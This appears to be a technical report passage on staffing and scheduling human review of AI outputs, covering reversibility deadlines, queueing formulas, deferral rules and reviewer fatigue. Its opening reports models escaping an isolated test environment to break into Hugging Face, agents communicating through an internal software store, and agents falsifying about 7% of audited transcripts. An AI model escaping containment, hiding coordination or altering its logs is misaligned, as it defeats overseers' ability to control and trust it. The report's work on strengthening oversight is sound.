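OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes monitoring the company's internal traffic in layers. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews what they find, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people. OpenAI says the aim is for responders to intervene before an incident escalates, so the useful measure of such a monitor is how long before serious damage it raises an alert.

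One such figure comes from an incident in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got out of an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the tests would show the models' full capabilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble went back to May, when agents began using an internal software store to communicate with one another, and included an outage they caused in early July. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the company's conclusion that its current monitor, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

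With a day's warning, a reviewer who took an hour to respond would still have been in time. But OpenAI reached this conclusion after the event, about a single incident, and it doesn't show how many false alarms the security team would have had to check before finding the real one. The logs may also be unreliable. Henry reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all on a small scale. Anyone who relies on later review should store the logs where the agent can't edit them.

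### When the deadline passes

An action's *reversibility window* is Besanson's term for the time in which someone can undo it without the cost growing. If the expected wait for a reviewer is longer than this window, escalating the action is useless because the verdict will come too late to act on. The team then has to add reviewers, escalate earlier, block that kind of action outright, or deny by default. In Besanson's worked example, an agent's purchase order for €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the system denies the order if no manager answers by then.

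The expected wait is a weak test because it is an average. If waits averaged 5 minutes and followed an exponential distribution, 14% of them would exceed 10 minutes. The late share is a better test. The purchase order also shows two different time limits. While the system holds the order, there is nothing to undo, so the 600 seconds are how long the business is willing to wait. The reversibility window applies to actions that the system releases before review. A payment may have a reversibility window of zero but be able to wait until tomorrow. An agent may need an edit in place within seconds, even if the edit can be reversed for a week.

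Besanson requires denial as the default for every escalated action, on the grounds that default approval would make human oversight disappear just when reviewers are busiest. The cost rule from earlier in the report is more flexible. If no verdict has arrived by the deadline, the system should withhold the output when

*hs* > (1 − *h*)*b*

meaning that the expected harm from releasing it exceeds the expected cost of a wrongful block. In the invented service, 8% of escalated outputs are harmful, so withholding is better if a released harm is more than 11.5 times as bad as a wrongful block. The probability should be that of the late outputs, however. If reviewers take the highest scores first, the outputs still waiting at the deadline are less likely to be harmful. At 2%, the harm would have to be 49 times as bad.

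Suppose that in a busy hour 20% of the escalated outputs are late, and that these are a random sample.

| | Harms released | Harmless outputs withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No late reviews | 2.8 | 0 |
| 20% late, default release | 4.24 | 0 |
| 20% late, default withhold | 2.64 | 18.4 |

With default withholding, the service releases fewer harmful outputs when reviewers are late than when they are on time, because late reviewers can't mistakenly approve them. An operator who looked only at the miss rate would think the service was getting safer as its reviewers fell behind.

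The loss from those 18.4 withheld outputs depends on whether a later verdict can still release them. A purchase order is usually worth almost as much an hour later, but someone who asked a chatbot a question has probably left by then. Withholding an output can also do damage. If an agent proposes to reverse a faulty software update that has taken a shop offline, denying the action by default keeps the shop offline until a reviewer gets to it.

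Outages add to these losses. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) would let an action proceed only if every part of the system that must enforce the decision confirms it has done so. If an action depended on five parts, each working 99.9% of the time and failing independently, outages would stop about 0.5% of actions. That is five times the share of actions that are harmful in a service like the invented one.

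Users can also respond by switching the check off. Many Claude Code users had already allowed almost any command in advance to avoid permission prompts. In the busy hour above, the miss rate is 42% under default release, 26% under default withholding, and 100% for users who disable the check. If harms are spread evenly among users, default withholding lets through more harm than default release once about 22% of users have disabled the check. Nobody seems to have measured how many withheld outputs it takes before a user does so, so a team should track how often it happens and not assume that the stricter default is safer.

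### Gaining time

The slow check can start before the output is complete. If a model takes 3 seconds to write an answer and the slow check starts its 4 seconds of work as soon as the request arrives, the user waits 1 second after the answer is ready instead of 4. The replayed attacks on Beam suggest that the request and the model's early reasoning often contain enough evidence for a verdict. But a verdict on the request alone doesn't account for how the model responds. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) studies the difference between a harmful request and a harmful result, using part of the answer to judge the outcome. Starting early works best if the slow check can update its verdict as the answer arrives.

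A check can also do less work each time. OpenAI's *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets* describes keeping earlier responses in memory, so that some safety classifiers process only what is new. In the earlier example of a 100-message session, a classifier would then read 100 messages instead of 5,050. But it could miss a harm spread over several messages, unless it carries some memory forward as the Beam probe does.

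OpenAI also runs work such as billing at the same time as the next request, because the user doesn't need to wait for it. Similarly, while a reviewer finds out who owns the branches an agent wants to delete, the agent can run the tests or update the documentation, as long as that work doesn't depend on the branches being gone.

The largest gains come from changing the action so that someone can still reverse it. An email can sit in an outbox for 10 minutes, and a deletion can move files to a folder that the system empties after 30 days. A payment system can reserve the money now and transfer it tomorrow. Each change extends the review deadline from seconds to minutes or days, which gives a person enough time to check the action. Tallam lists six ways to intervene besides allowing or denying an action: pause it, escalate it, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until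 some condition holds, or roll it back. Narrowing permissions is useful during a wait because an agent that can read a database but not change it can often keep working.

Teams should test these reversals before relying on them, and should also track what the agent builds on an unreviewed action. An unreviewed edit is easy to reverse while nothing depends on it. If the agent makes another 20 edits on top of it, a reviewer who rejects the first may have to discard all 21, and will be under some pressure to approve it. Limiting how many further actions an agent can build on an unreviewed one limits how much work a rejection would undo.

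## Staffing the review queue and adjusting to congestion

The invented service escalates 100 outputs an hour, and each takes 2 minutes to review, which makes 200 minutes of work. Four reviewers have 240 minutes between them, so on average they have time to spare. But escalations don't arrive evenly. If they come independently at a steady average rate, about one six-minute stretch in five brings 13 or more, and four reviewers finish only about 12 in that time. Reviewers can clear a backlog during a quiet stretch, but they can't review outputs that haven't arrived yet, so some of their spare time always goes unused.

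### How many outputs wait, and how long

The *arrival rate* *A* is the number of escalations per hour, here 100. The *service rate* *μ* is the number of reviews one person completes per hour when busy, here 30. The load *L* = *A*/*μ* is the number of reviewers the work would occupy if they never paused, here 3.33. With *N* reviewers, *utilisation* is *L*/*N*, the share of their time spent reviewing.

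The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out the chance of having to wait in the early 20th century, for telephone exchanges. In what engineers call the Erlang-C formula,

*X* = (*L*^*N* / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *L*)

chance of waiting = *X* / (1 + *L* + *L*²/2! + … + *L*^(*N*−1)/(*N*−1)! + *X*)

For four reviewers, *X* is 30.9 and the other terms add up to 16.1, so 66% of escalated outputs have to wait. The chance of waiting past the deadline is smaller. Call-centre lecture notes from Technion, an Israeli university, express it through the spare reviewers, *N* − *L*. If the deadline is *k* times the average review time,

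late share = chance of waiting × exp(−*k*(*N* − *L*))

With a 5-minute deadline, *k* is 2.5.

| Reviewers | Escalations an hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Late share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 83% | 2.0 minutes | 12% |
| 5 | 100 | 67% | 0.4 minutes | 0.5% |
| 4 | 110 | 92% | 4.9 minutes | 36% |

Four reviewers have spare capacity equal to two thirds of one reviewer's time, and a 10% increase in traffic uses half of it. At 120 escalations an hour, they have no spare capacity and the queue grows without limit.

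Besanson also applies Erlang's formula to agents' escalations, and the last row of the table would just pass his test of the average wait.

With a late share of 12%, a service that releases late outputs misses about 3.7 of the 10 harmful outputs each hour, up from 2.8 with no delays. If it withholds late outputs instead, it misses about 2.7 but also withholds about 11 harmless outputs an hour. The choice between the two defaults depends on the losses compared in the previous section.

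Large teams need proportionally less slack. Technion's rule of thumb is to staff the load plus a multiple of its square root. If the extra staff equal half the square root of the load, about 50% of arrivals wait, and if they equal twice the square root, about 2% wait. If the invented service grew tenfold, it would need 36 reviewers, not 50, to keep its late share below 0.1%. In another set of Technion slides, a team of 100 call-centre agents answers 88% of callers immediately at 87.5% utilisation. The four reviewers start only 34% of reviews immediately, even at a lower utilisation. At 99.1% utilisation, however, the call-centre team answers only 12% of callers immediately.

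A shared queue matters as much as the size of the team. According to *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024), content-moderation teams commonly assign posts to individual reviewers at random to spread the mental burden fairly. If the invented service did this, each reviewer would have a separate queue receiving 25 outputs an hour, and 55% of reviews would start late, compared with 12% under a shared queue. One reviewer could be idle while another had six outputs waiting. The service can instead spread the burden by rotating people through the difficult categories, while still letting whoever is free take the next output.

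### Bursts and uneven reviews

Erlang's formula assumes that escalations arrive independently, at a rate that stays constant long enough for the queue to reach a steady state. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and that reviewers take escalations in order of arrival and eventually review them all.

Uneven review times lengthen the queue even if the average review time stays the same. A standard approximation multiplies the average wait in Erlang's model by the average of two numbers, one for the times between arrivals and one for review times. Each number is the variance of those times divided by their squared mean, and both equal 1 in Erlang's model. If every review took exactly 2 minutes, the second number would be 0 and the average wait would fall from 2 minutes to 1. If nine reviews in ten took 1 minute and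 the tenth took 11, the second number would be 2.25 and the average wait would rise to 3.2 minutes. A team can reduce this effect by giving long investigations to a separate person, as long as that person has enough to do.

Bursts do more damage. An agent stuck in a loop might send 30 similar requests at once, and even if all four reviewers were free, they would start only about 14 of these within 5 minutes. Daily cycles matter too, because an average of 100 outputs an hour could consist of hours with 60 and hours with 140. In a busy hour, the queue would grow by at least 20, and an output arriving at the end would wait about 10 minutes. A manager should therefore staff for the busiest hours and use the formula only as a first estimate. Replaying a month of logged arrivals and review times through a simple simulation takes an afternoon and doesn't depend on any of the formula's assumptions.

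The formula is too pessimistic when each agent stops until it gets a verdict. A stopped agent can't send another escalation, so arrivals slow down as the queue grows. If the reviewers serve only a dozen such agents, the queue can never hold more than a dozen outputs.

### Why a fixed threshold fails

If traffic rises by 10% and the threshold stays the same, the service escalates 110 outputs an hour, including 8.8 harmful ones. Reviews of 36% of the escalated outputs are late, so those outputs are released and reviewers stop only 5.1 harms an hour. If the service instead raised the threshold until it escalated 100 outputs an hour again, reviewers would stop 6.3, even if the ten outputs no longer escalated were as likely to be harmful as the rest. On a quiet night, the same fixed threshold escalates too few outputs, so harmful ones are released without review while reviewers are idle.

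The review queue shows how scarce review time is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls escalation a "budgeted online decision" and warns that when teams review every action at the same depth, reviewers skim, queues stall or the check is weakened. The simplest rule based on the queue is to admit arrivals only while it is shorter than some fixed length. According to *Learning-Based Optimal Admission Control in a Single-Server Queuing System*, Naor showed in 1969 that this policy is best when all rates are known and constant. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, the length limit also depends on the AI's confidence in its own answer.

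In Wang and Rachev's model, the risk score an output needs for escalation rises with the backlog, because each escalation delays everything behind it. The required score falls when the automatic check becomes less reliable, for instance when users start asking for something new. The two effects can conflict, since a less reliable check creates more work just when the queue is filling up. Wang and Rachev prove that beyond a certain combination of traffic and unreliability, no threshold can both meet the safety standard and keep the queue from growing without limit, so the team needs more reviewers or less traffic.

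Congestion should also affect how long each review takes. In *Queue & AI* (2026), each extra minute of checking removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, so reviewers find the easy errors in the first minutes and fewer errors later. The best time to stop is when another minute would prevent less harm than its delay would cause. In the invented service, 2 minutes of review leave 10% of harms unrecognised. If the delay from each minute of review caused twice as much harm, the best policy would be to review for 1.4 minutes and leave 20% unrecognised. At 110 escalations an hour, that would cut the system's miss rate from 54% to about 36%, because almost no review would be late. Shortening reviews in this way is a deliberate change of policy, unlike the mistakes reviewers make because they feel rushed.

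### BACID

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) gives a complete rule for adjusting to congestion, called Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay (BACID). The rule needs no forecast of traffic or staffing. The paper's example is a social network where each post has a type, such as a set of features that a model extracts, and stays visible for a limited lifetime. Time is divided into short periods, with at most one new post in each.

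1. The system makes a provisional decision. It keeps the post up if posts of that type do no harm on balance, and removes it otherwise. This decision stands until a reviewer reverses it.
2. It estimates the loss from never reviewing the post, which is the expected loss per period under the better automatic decision, multiplied by the post's lifetime. This corresponds to the smaller of *hs* and (1 − *h*)*b* in the earlier cost rule.
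3. It multiplies that loss by a constant *β* and escalates the post if the result is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting.
4. When choosing what to review next, it multiplies the number waiting of each type by the speed at which reviewers handle that type. It picks the type with the largest product and takes the oldest post.

With 4 types of post and a longest lifetime of 100 periods, Lykouris and Weng's formula sets *β* to 1/√(4 × 100), or 0.05. If a type has an expected loss of 0.5 per period and a lifetime of 100 periods, the expected loss from not reviewing a post is 50, and 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. The system escalates such a post if at most two others of its type are waiting. For a type with the same lifetime but an expected loss of 0.1 per period, the product is 0.5, so the system escalates a post only if no others of its type are waiting.

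The queue length serves as λ, the weight on review time in the earlier cost rule. When reviewers fall behind, the queue grows and λ rises, so only posts with more at stake enter the queue. λ falls again as reviewers catch up. Nobody has to calculate the right λ in advance or track when reviewers are away.

A larger *β* admits more posts to the queue, which lengthens it but leaves fewer posts to the automatic decision. Lykouris and Weng show that the loss from delay grows at most in proportion to *β* times the number of types times the longest lifetime, while the extra loss from unreviewed posts is at most proportional to 1/*β*. The formula for *β* makes the two grow at the same rate.

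Lykouris and Weng's guarantee compares BACID with an idealised planner who knows all future traffic and staffing and whose escalated posts are reviewed without delay. BACID's extra loss per period grows no faster than the square root of the product of the number of types and the longest lifetime. If posts stayed visible 100 times as long, this bound would be about 10 times as high. Escalating nothing or escalating everything can produce an extra loss that grows in proportion to the lifetime, so it would be 100 times as high. In their example, one post arrives per period and reviewers can handle half of them. If the system escalates everything, the queue grows until most posts reach the end of their lifetimes before anyone reviews them. With only one type of post, a fixed threshold escalates either all or none, so it does no better. They also prove that in some settings every deterministic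 policy with fixed rules loses at least a sixth of the square root of the lifetime, so no such policy can improve on square-root growth.

In simulations, BACID did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue, even when those rules could adapt to changing traffic and staffing. The model assumes that reviewers are always right and that a late review still prevents the rest of the harm. It therefore suits outputs that are released first and reviewed afterwards. When an agent is waiting for a command to be reviewed, a verdict after the deadline may be useless, so the rule also needs a limit on waiting time.

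BACID requires an estimate of how harmful each type is, which the system can learn only from reviews. A common approach is optimism, which here means assuming the highest plausible loss for types with few reviews, so that they get escalated and their estimates improve. Lykouris and Weng construct a case where this fails. In it, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but text posts stay visible 96 times as long, so the text queue is always longer. Reviewers never get to a video, so the system has no data on videos and keeps them all up.

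Their learning version adds a second queue with room for one post. A post enters it when it is still unclear whether its type is harmful on balance, and reviewers check it before any other post. This takes little review time, and the extra loss from learning shrinks as data accumulate. Another version handles thousands of types by estimating harm from shared features. It also counts all waiting posts that take about equally long to review, because with thousands of types the queue would rarely hold two posts of the same type, and counting by type would make each post appear to have no competition for review.

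### Whom to review first

When reviewers take outputs in order of arrival, every output has the same chance of being late. Changing the order can shorten the average wait only if it favours quick reviews, but it can also change which outputs wait longer. Suppose the service marks 20 of its 100 hourly escalations as urgent, and reviewers always take those first without interrupting a review in progress. The average wait for urgent outputs falls from 2 minutes to 24 seconds, and only about 1 in 6,000 of their reviews starts late. The average wait for the other 80 outputs rises to 2.4 minutes. If most of the harms are among the urgent 20, this does nearly as much good as hiring another reviewer.

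The advantage depends on marking few outputs as urgent. If the service marked 80 of the 100, those 80 would wait a minute on average and 2.3% of them would be late. Every harmless output marked urgent delays the dangerous ones behind it.

Lee and colleagues study how a scheduler should allow for such mistakes. The usual rule multiplies the harm from another minute's delay by the speed of review and serves the class with the highest result. They show that this rule is suboptimal when a fallible model assigns the classes, because the harm depends on each output's true class. Their correction uses the classifier's error rates to work out the mix of true classes behind each label, then averages the harm over that mix. Suppose a minute's delay does 10 units of harm for a truly urgent output and 1 for any other. If 30% of the outputs labelled urgent really are, the average for that label is 0.3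 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. If 5% of those labelled ordinary are urgent, the average for that label is 1.45. Urgent labels should therefore count for about 2.6 times as much as ordinary ones, not 10 times. If the harm from another minute grows in proportion to the time already spent waiting, an output labelled ordinary should go first once it has waited about 2.6 times as long as one labelled urgent.

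Lee and colleagues prove that their rule is close to the best possible when reviewers are almost fully occupied. They tested it on real online comments, with ten classes and toxicity classifiers fine-tuned from language models. It beat the best of 672 versions of a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning. The results of those versions varied widely with their settings.

Reviewing the output with the nearest deadline first makes sense when deadlines differ. If a payment can wait until tomorrow, there is no harm in first checking a command that has 2 minutes left. But when reviewers can't check everything in time, this rule keeps them busy with whatever is about to expire, however trivial, and one long review can make many others late. Under heavy load, reviewers should prioritize the outputs where they can prevent the most harm per minute of review, and use deadlines only to see which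 outputs can safely wait.

If the outputs are already public, the harm depends on how many people will see them before the review. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes three rules that platforms use to choose which post to review next. The first picks the post most likely to violate the platform's policies. The second ranks posts by that probability multiplied by their views in the latest period, and the third uses predicted remaining views instead. None of these rules accounts for the fact that it may be better to wait for more information before reviewing a post.

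In the paper's example, one reviewer can check one post per period, and a new text and a new video arrive each period. The text does 2 units of harm per period for five periods. The video does 3 units in its first period, then either stops or does 6 in each of the next four, with equal probability. Rules based on current or expected remaining harm always choose the new video, so the texts go unreviewed and do 10 units of harm each. If the reviewer instead waits a period to see whether the video keeps doing harm, every video does 3 units, but half of the time the reviewer is free to check a text. Unreviewed texts then add an average of 5 units per period, so total harm falls from 10 to 8 units per period.

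Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a score. They multiply the probability of a violation by the sum of the last period's views and the predicted remaining views, but cap the prediction because reviewers can still check the post later if it spreads. In simulations with real viewing histories from YouTube and invented violation probabilities, their rule reduced views of violating posts by at least 3.6% compared with existing practice. It matched the existing rules' results with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. An AI service could use the same score to rank released answers that users may share, but it is not useful for outputs the system is holding back.

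### Dropping outputs that have expired

Erlang's formula assumes that everyone in the queue waits as long as it takes. TU Clausthal's *Extended Erlang C formular* allows for callers who give up, which shortens the queue for those who stay. Outputs don't leave the queue by themselves, but the system can remove them once the deadline has passed and the default action has taken effect. Otherwise a reviewer spends 2 minutes on a decision that no longer matters while another output expires.

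With a 5-minute deadline, removing expired outputs has a large effect.

| Reviewers | Escalations an hour | Late share if reviewers finish the queue | Late share if expired outputs leave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | Queue grows without limit | 15% |
| 4 | 100 | 12% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 110 | 36% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Three reviewers who skip expired outputs do almost as well as four who don't. Skipping also weakens the case for hiring a fifth reviewer. With release as the default, a fifth reviewer prevents 0.86 harms an hour if the team doesn't skip expired outputs. If the team does skip them, four reviewers already miss only about 3 harms an hour, and a fifth prevents just 0.15 more.

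When the queue is too long for an output to be reviewed in time, the system can also apply the default action immediately, which spares the user a 5-minute wait. Four busy reviewers start about 10 reviews in 5 minutes, so an output that arrives with 15 ahead of it will probably expire. If that output has a high score, the system should place it nearer the front of the queue instead.

A late review can still be useful for outputs like the withheld purchase order or the reversible edit in the previous section. These belong in a second queue that reviewers work through only when the first is empty. Four reviewers have about 40 spare minutes an hour, which is usually enough to review the two or three outputs that expire.

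### Choosing staff, threshold and deadline together

Once the designer chooses two of these, the third is determined. The table gives the most escalations per hour that a team can handle with at most 1% late, assuming 2-minute reviews in order of arrival and that expired outputs stay in the queue.

| Reviewers | 1-minute deadline | 5-minute deadline | 10-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19 | 49 | 66 |
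| 4 | 36 | 77 | 95 |
| 5 | 56 | 106 | 125 |
| 6 | 77 | 135 | 154 |

A service that escalates 100 outputs an hour with a 5-minute deadline needs five reviewers. If it has only four, it must cut escalations to 77 an hour or extend the deadline to a little over 10 minutes. With a 1-minute deadline, six reviewers would be idle more than half the time, which suggests having a model review those outputs instead.

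The deadline is the best place to start, because it depends mostly on the action and how easily someone can undo it. If the verdict has to arrive within 5 minutes, a 2-minute review must begin within 3. With four reviewers and 100 escalations an hour, about 24% of reviews would start too late. The next step is to count escalations at several thresholds during the busiest hours of real traffic, and to time the reviews. The table or a simulation then gives the number of reviewers needed for each threshold.

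The designer should compare the resulting combinations by the harms they let through rather than by the late share. With four reviewers, cutting escalations from 100 to 77 reduces the late share from 12% to 1%. But if late outputs are released, this only helps if fewer than about 4% of the 23 lowest-scoring outputs (0.9 outputs) are harmful. If more are harmful, it is better to escalate all 100 and accept that some reviews will be late.

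The comparison should also include the fast check, since a better one sends reviewers fewer harmless outputs. Lee and colleagues choose the level of automatic filtering and the number of reviewers together, adding up the costs of filtering, hiring and delay. They find that ordinary accuracy measures reflect the total cost only when filtering or hiring accounts for most of it. A second-stage model can also shorten the queue. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies a service that decides how much effort a chatbot should spend on each task before passing it to a person, while still learning which tasks the chatbot can handle.

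Finally, the team needs a plan for days when traffic exceeds every estimate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends limiting each reviewer's load and tracking the age of the queue, approvals per hour and the time spent on each approval. When the load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Call centres can't pause their incoming calls in the same way. With four reviewers and 140 escalations an hour, pausing agents that account for 40 of them would bring the queue back under control within minutes, and those agents could resume once it had cleared.

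## How reliable the human reviewer is under load

Most deferral methods assume that the reviewer is either always right, as in BACID, or wrong at a fixed rate. The invented service uses a fixed rate, with reviewers recognising 90% of harms throughout a shift. Even the methods that learn each reviewer's strengths treat those strengths as constant. If reviewers get worse as they review more, the escalation rate affects the slow check's accuracy as well as its workload.

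### A trial with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. In a test environment, they approved or rejected an agent's commands. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

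Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. Auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed about the same. If reviewers at the invented service recognised 13.6% of harms, the system's miss rate would be 89% instead of 28%.

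Testers also added little to the automatic check. They blocked 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. Requiring a tester to approve every command auto mode allowed would have reduced the share of dangerous commands getting through only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing at stake, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command after 50 prompts, so the 5% is hard to judge. It also doesn't report how often testers blocked harmless commands. Anthropic makes auto mode and published the study to explain why auto mode was becoming the default. These limits probably don't explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%, but someone whose only job is reviewing might do much better than 14%.

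Users of Claude Code reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Most commands are harmless, and a user may reject a plan just to get a different approach, so these figures don't measure attention directly. Still, they suggest that people think harder about a few important questions than about many small ones.

Approval prompts can themselves make review less reliable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt lacked information users needed. For instance, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" approves whatever code that script contains.

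### Rare harms and long sessions

The testers were at a disadvantage because the dangerous command was rare and could come late in a long session. Psychologists have studied both problems for decades.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half the cases contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were still about as good at telling them from other items, but they needed much more evidence before reporting one. Professionals showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies found larger shifts in how much evidence people needed, a possible sign of publication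 bias, so the true shift may be smaller than the average. The experiments used images, so the results may not apply to reviewing commands or text.

If the effect carries over, a good fast check makes reviewers more accurate as well as less busy. In the invented service, the check raises the share of harmful outputs from 0.1% overall to 8% among those that reach a reviewer. A user who has to approve every command doesn't get this benefit, because nothing filters the commands first.

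The evidence on long sessions is less consistent. Wartime radar operators detected fewer targets after 30 to 45 minutes, and many laboratory studies have found similar declines. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found no significant fall in cancer detection as experts read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. The study covered 360 experts and more than a million women. The experts also got faster, and the share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, mostly because of fewer false alarms. The study's margin of error still allows for a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of detecting a cancer over 200 readings.

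*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) did find a decline in detection across 2.9 million readings in Norway. Radiologists flagged an estimated 88.6% of cancers at the 10th position in a batch and 85.9% at the 150th. These percentages exclude cancers missed by both radiologists who read the case. False alarms also fell, as in England, so the radiologists may have become more willing to call a case normal rather than worse at reading it.

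Both declines are far smaller than the testers' drop from 17% to 5%. Radiologists are specialists who read for real patients and set their own pace, whereas the testers were trying to get through a coding task while prompts interrupted them. No study has compared the two situations directly, but the number of reviews alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

### When more escalation catches less

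Suppose the invented service has five reviewers and lowers its threshold so that it escalates 130 outputs an hour instead of 100, which raises the number of harmful outputs escalated from 8 to 8.4. If reviewers still recognise 90% of them, they catch 7.56 an hour instead of 7.2. But each reviewer now has 30% more to read, and the share of harmful outputs in the queue has fallen from 8% to 6.5%. If either change brings the recognition rate below 85.7%, the service catches fewer harmful outputs than before. Escalating more outputs helps only if the number of harmful outputs escalated rises by a larger factor than the recognition rate falls.

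Turan simulated this feedback with the 125 coding-agent actions described earlier, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a set number of reviews. After that, each review lowers the chance of recognising a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through if everything is escalated |
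|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25 reviews, escalating everything lets through 57% of dangerous actions, compared with 42% at the best escalation rate. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, so these results show only what would happen if people tired in this way. The curve starts at 100%, while Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% even early in a session.

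The result also depends on the order of review. Even the most tired simulated reviewer recognises 20% of dangerous actions, so an extra review at the end of the queue can't do harm. Escalating everything does worse because harmless actions come before dangerous ones and tire the reviewer. If the reviewer took the highest-scoring actions first, the extra actions would come last, and escalating them would never let more dangerous actions through. A service can sort a waiting batch this way, but it can't sort a whole day's commands if agents need answers as they work.

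### Deferral rules that allow for fatigue

FALCON, a method by Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, takes into account how many cases the reviewer has already handled. It assumes that accuracy first rises as the person warms up, then falls along an S-shaped curve:

accuracy after *n* reviews = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(*k*(*n* − midpoint)))

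With a peak of 100%, a floor of 70%, a midpoint of 75 reviews and *k* = 0.1, the reviewer's accuracy is about 98% after 50 reviews, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100. Each deferral therefore makes later ones less useful. A rule that treats each case separately can't account for this, so Zhang and colleagues train theirs by reinforcement learning on whole sequences of 100 or 200 images. Two adjustable penalties keep the number of deferrals between lower and upper limits, much as λ limits review time.

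When trained and tested on the same fatigue pattern, FALCON beat the best of four methods that assume constant human accuracy by 5.0 points with rapid fatigue, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 0.8 when the person's accuracy stayed high. These figures compare each method's accuracy averaged over every possible split of work between the AI and the person. FALCON therefore helps little when reviewers barely tire, as seems to be the case for the screening radiologists.

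All the reviewers in these tests were simulated, though one test used a decline that a 1997 study had measured in radiologists, from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. In the model, every case is equally tiring and reviewers don't recover until the next session.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) use a rule that learns how accuracy changes over a session, without assuming a particular curve. The rule also uses whether the reviewer's last checked answer was right. In an existing set of image labels, they found nine people who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of a session. They chose these people for the decline, so the finding doesn't show how common it is.

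Mou and colleagues replayed three annotators' real answers and found that accounting for time improved the system's accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points over a rule that ignored it, though the smallest gain could be chance. In simulations based on the same annotators, withholding all feedback about the person's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from the expected pattern of the person's accuracy over time. Feedback mattered more when the person departed from that pattern. But a rule that stops deferring to a tired reviewer gets no new feedback about them, so they suggest deferring occasionally to check whether the person has recovered. A safety team may also never discover that a reviewer wrongly approved an output.

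### Whose harms count as missed

A reviewer who isn't tired at all may approve an action that a colleague would block. In Turan's test, the three roles played by one language model had an overall agreement of 0.52, as mentioned earlier. This figure is a kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The cautious and compliance roles agreed fairly well, at 0.71, but the pragmatic role agreed less with both, at 0.42 with the cautious role and 0.47 with the compliance role. Nobody seems to have measured how well people agree on the same actions.

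The pragmatic role called 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious role only 45, so the pragmatic role considered at least 42 of the cautious role's 80 risky actions safe. A fully attentive pragmatic reviewer would therefore miss more than half of the risky actions as judged by the cautious role, but none as judged by the pragmatic role. Turan's simulation counts misses against one person's labels, which the majority of the three roles matched only 74% of the time.

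A miss rate therefore means little unless the team says who decided what counts as harmful. The team could have several people label a sample without time pressure, then report misses separately for cases they all consider harmful and cases they dispute. Misses in the first group are mostly lapses, which rest or a second look may prevent. Disputed cases need a clearer policy, because a better-rested reviewer would still apply the same standard. Disagreement can't explain much of the testers' 13.6%, since the commands were clearly dangerous.

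### Limiting the load and testing reviewers

The government-commissioned report *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends capping each reviewer's load but doesn't say how high the cap should be. No single number fits the evidence, because the testers were much worse after 50 prompts, while radiologists got only slightly worse over 150 readings. The evidence for compulsory breaks isn't strong either. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe a study in which baggage screeners who chose when to stop, up to a limit of an hour, detected as many simulated threats as those limited to 20 minutes. A team can set its own cap by plotting recognition against the number of reviews since the last break, but this requires cases with known answers.

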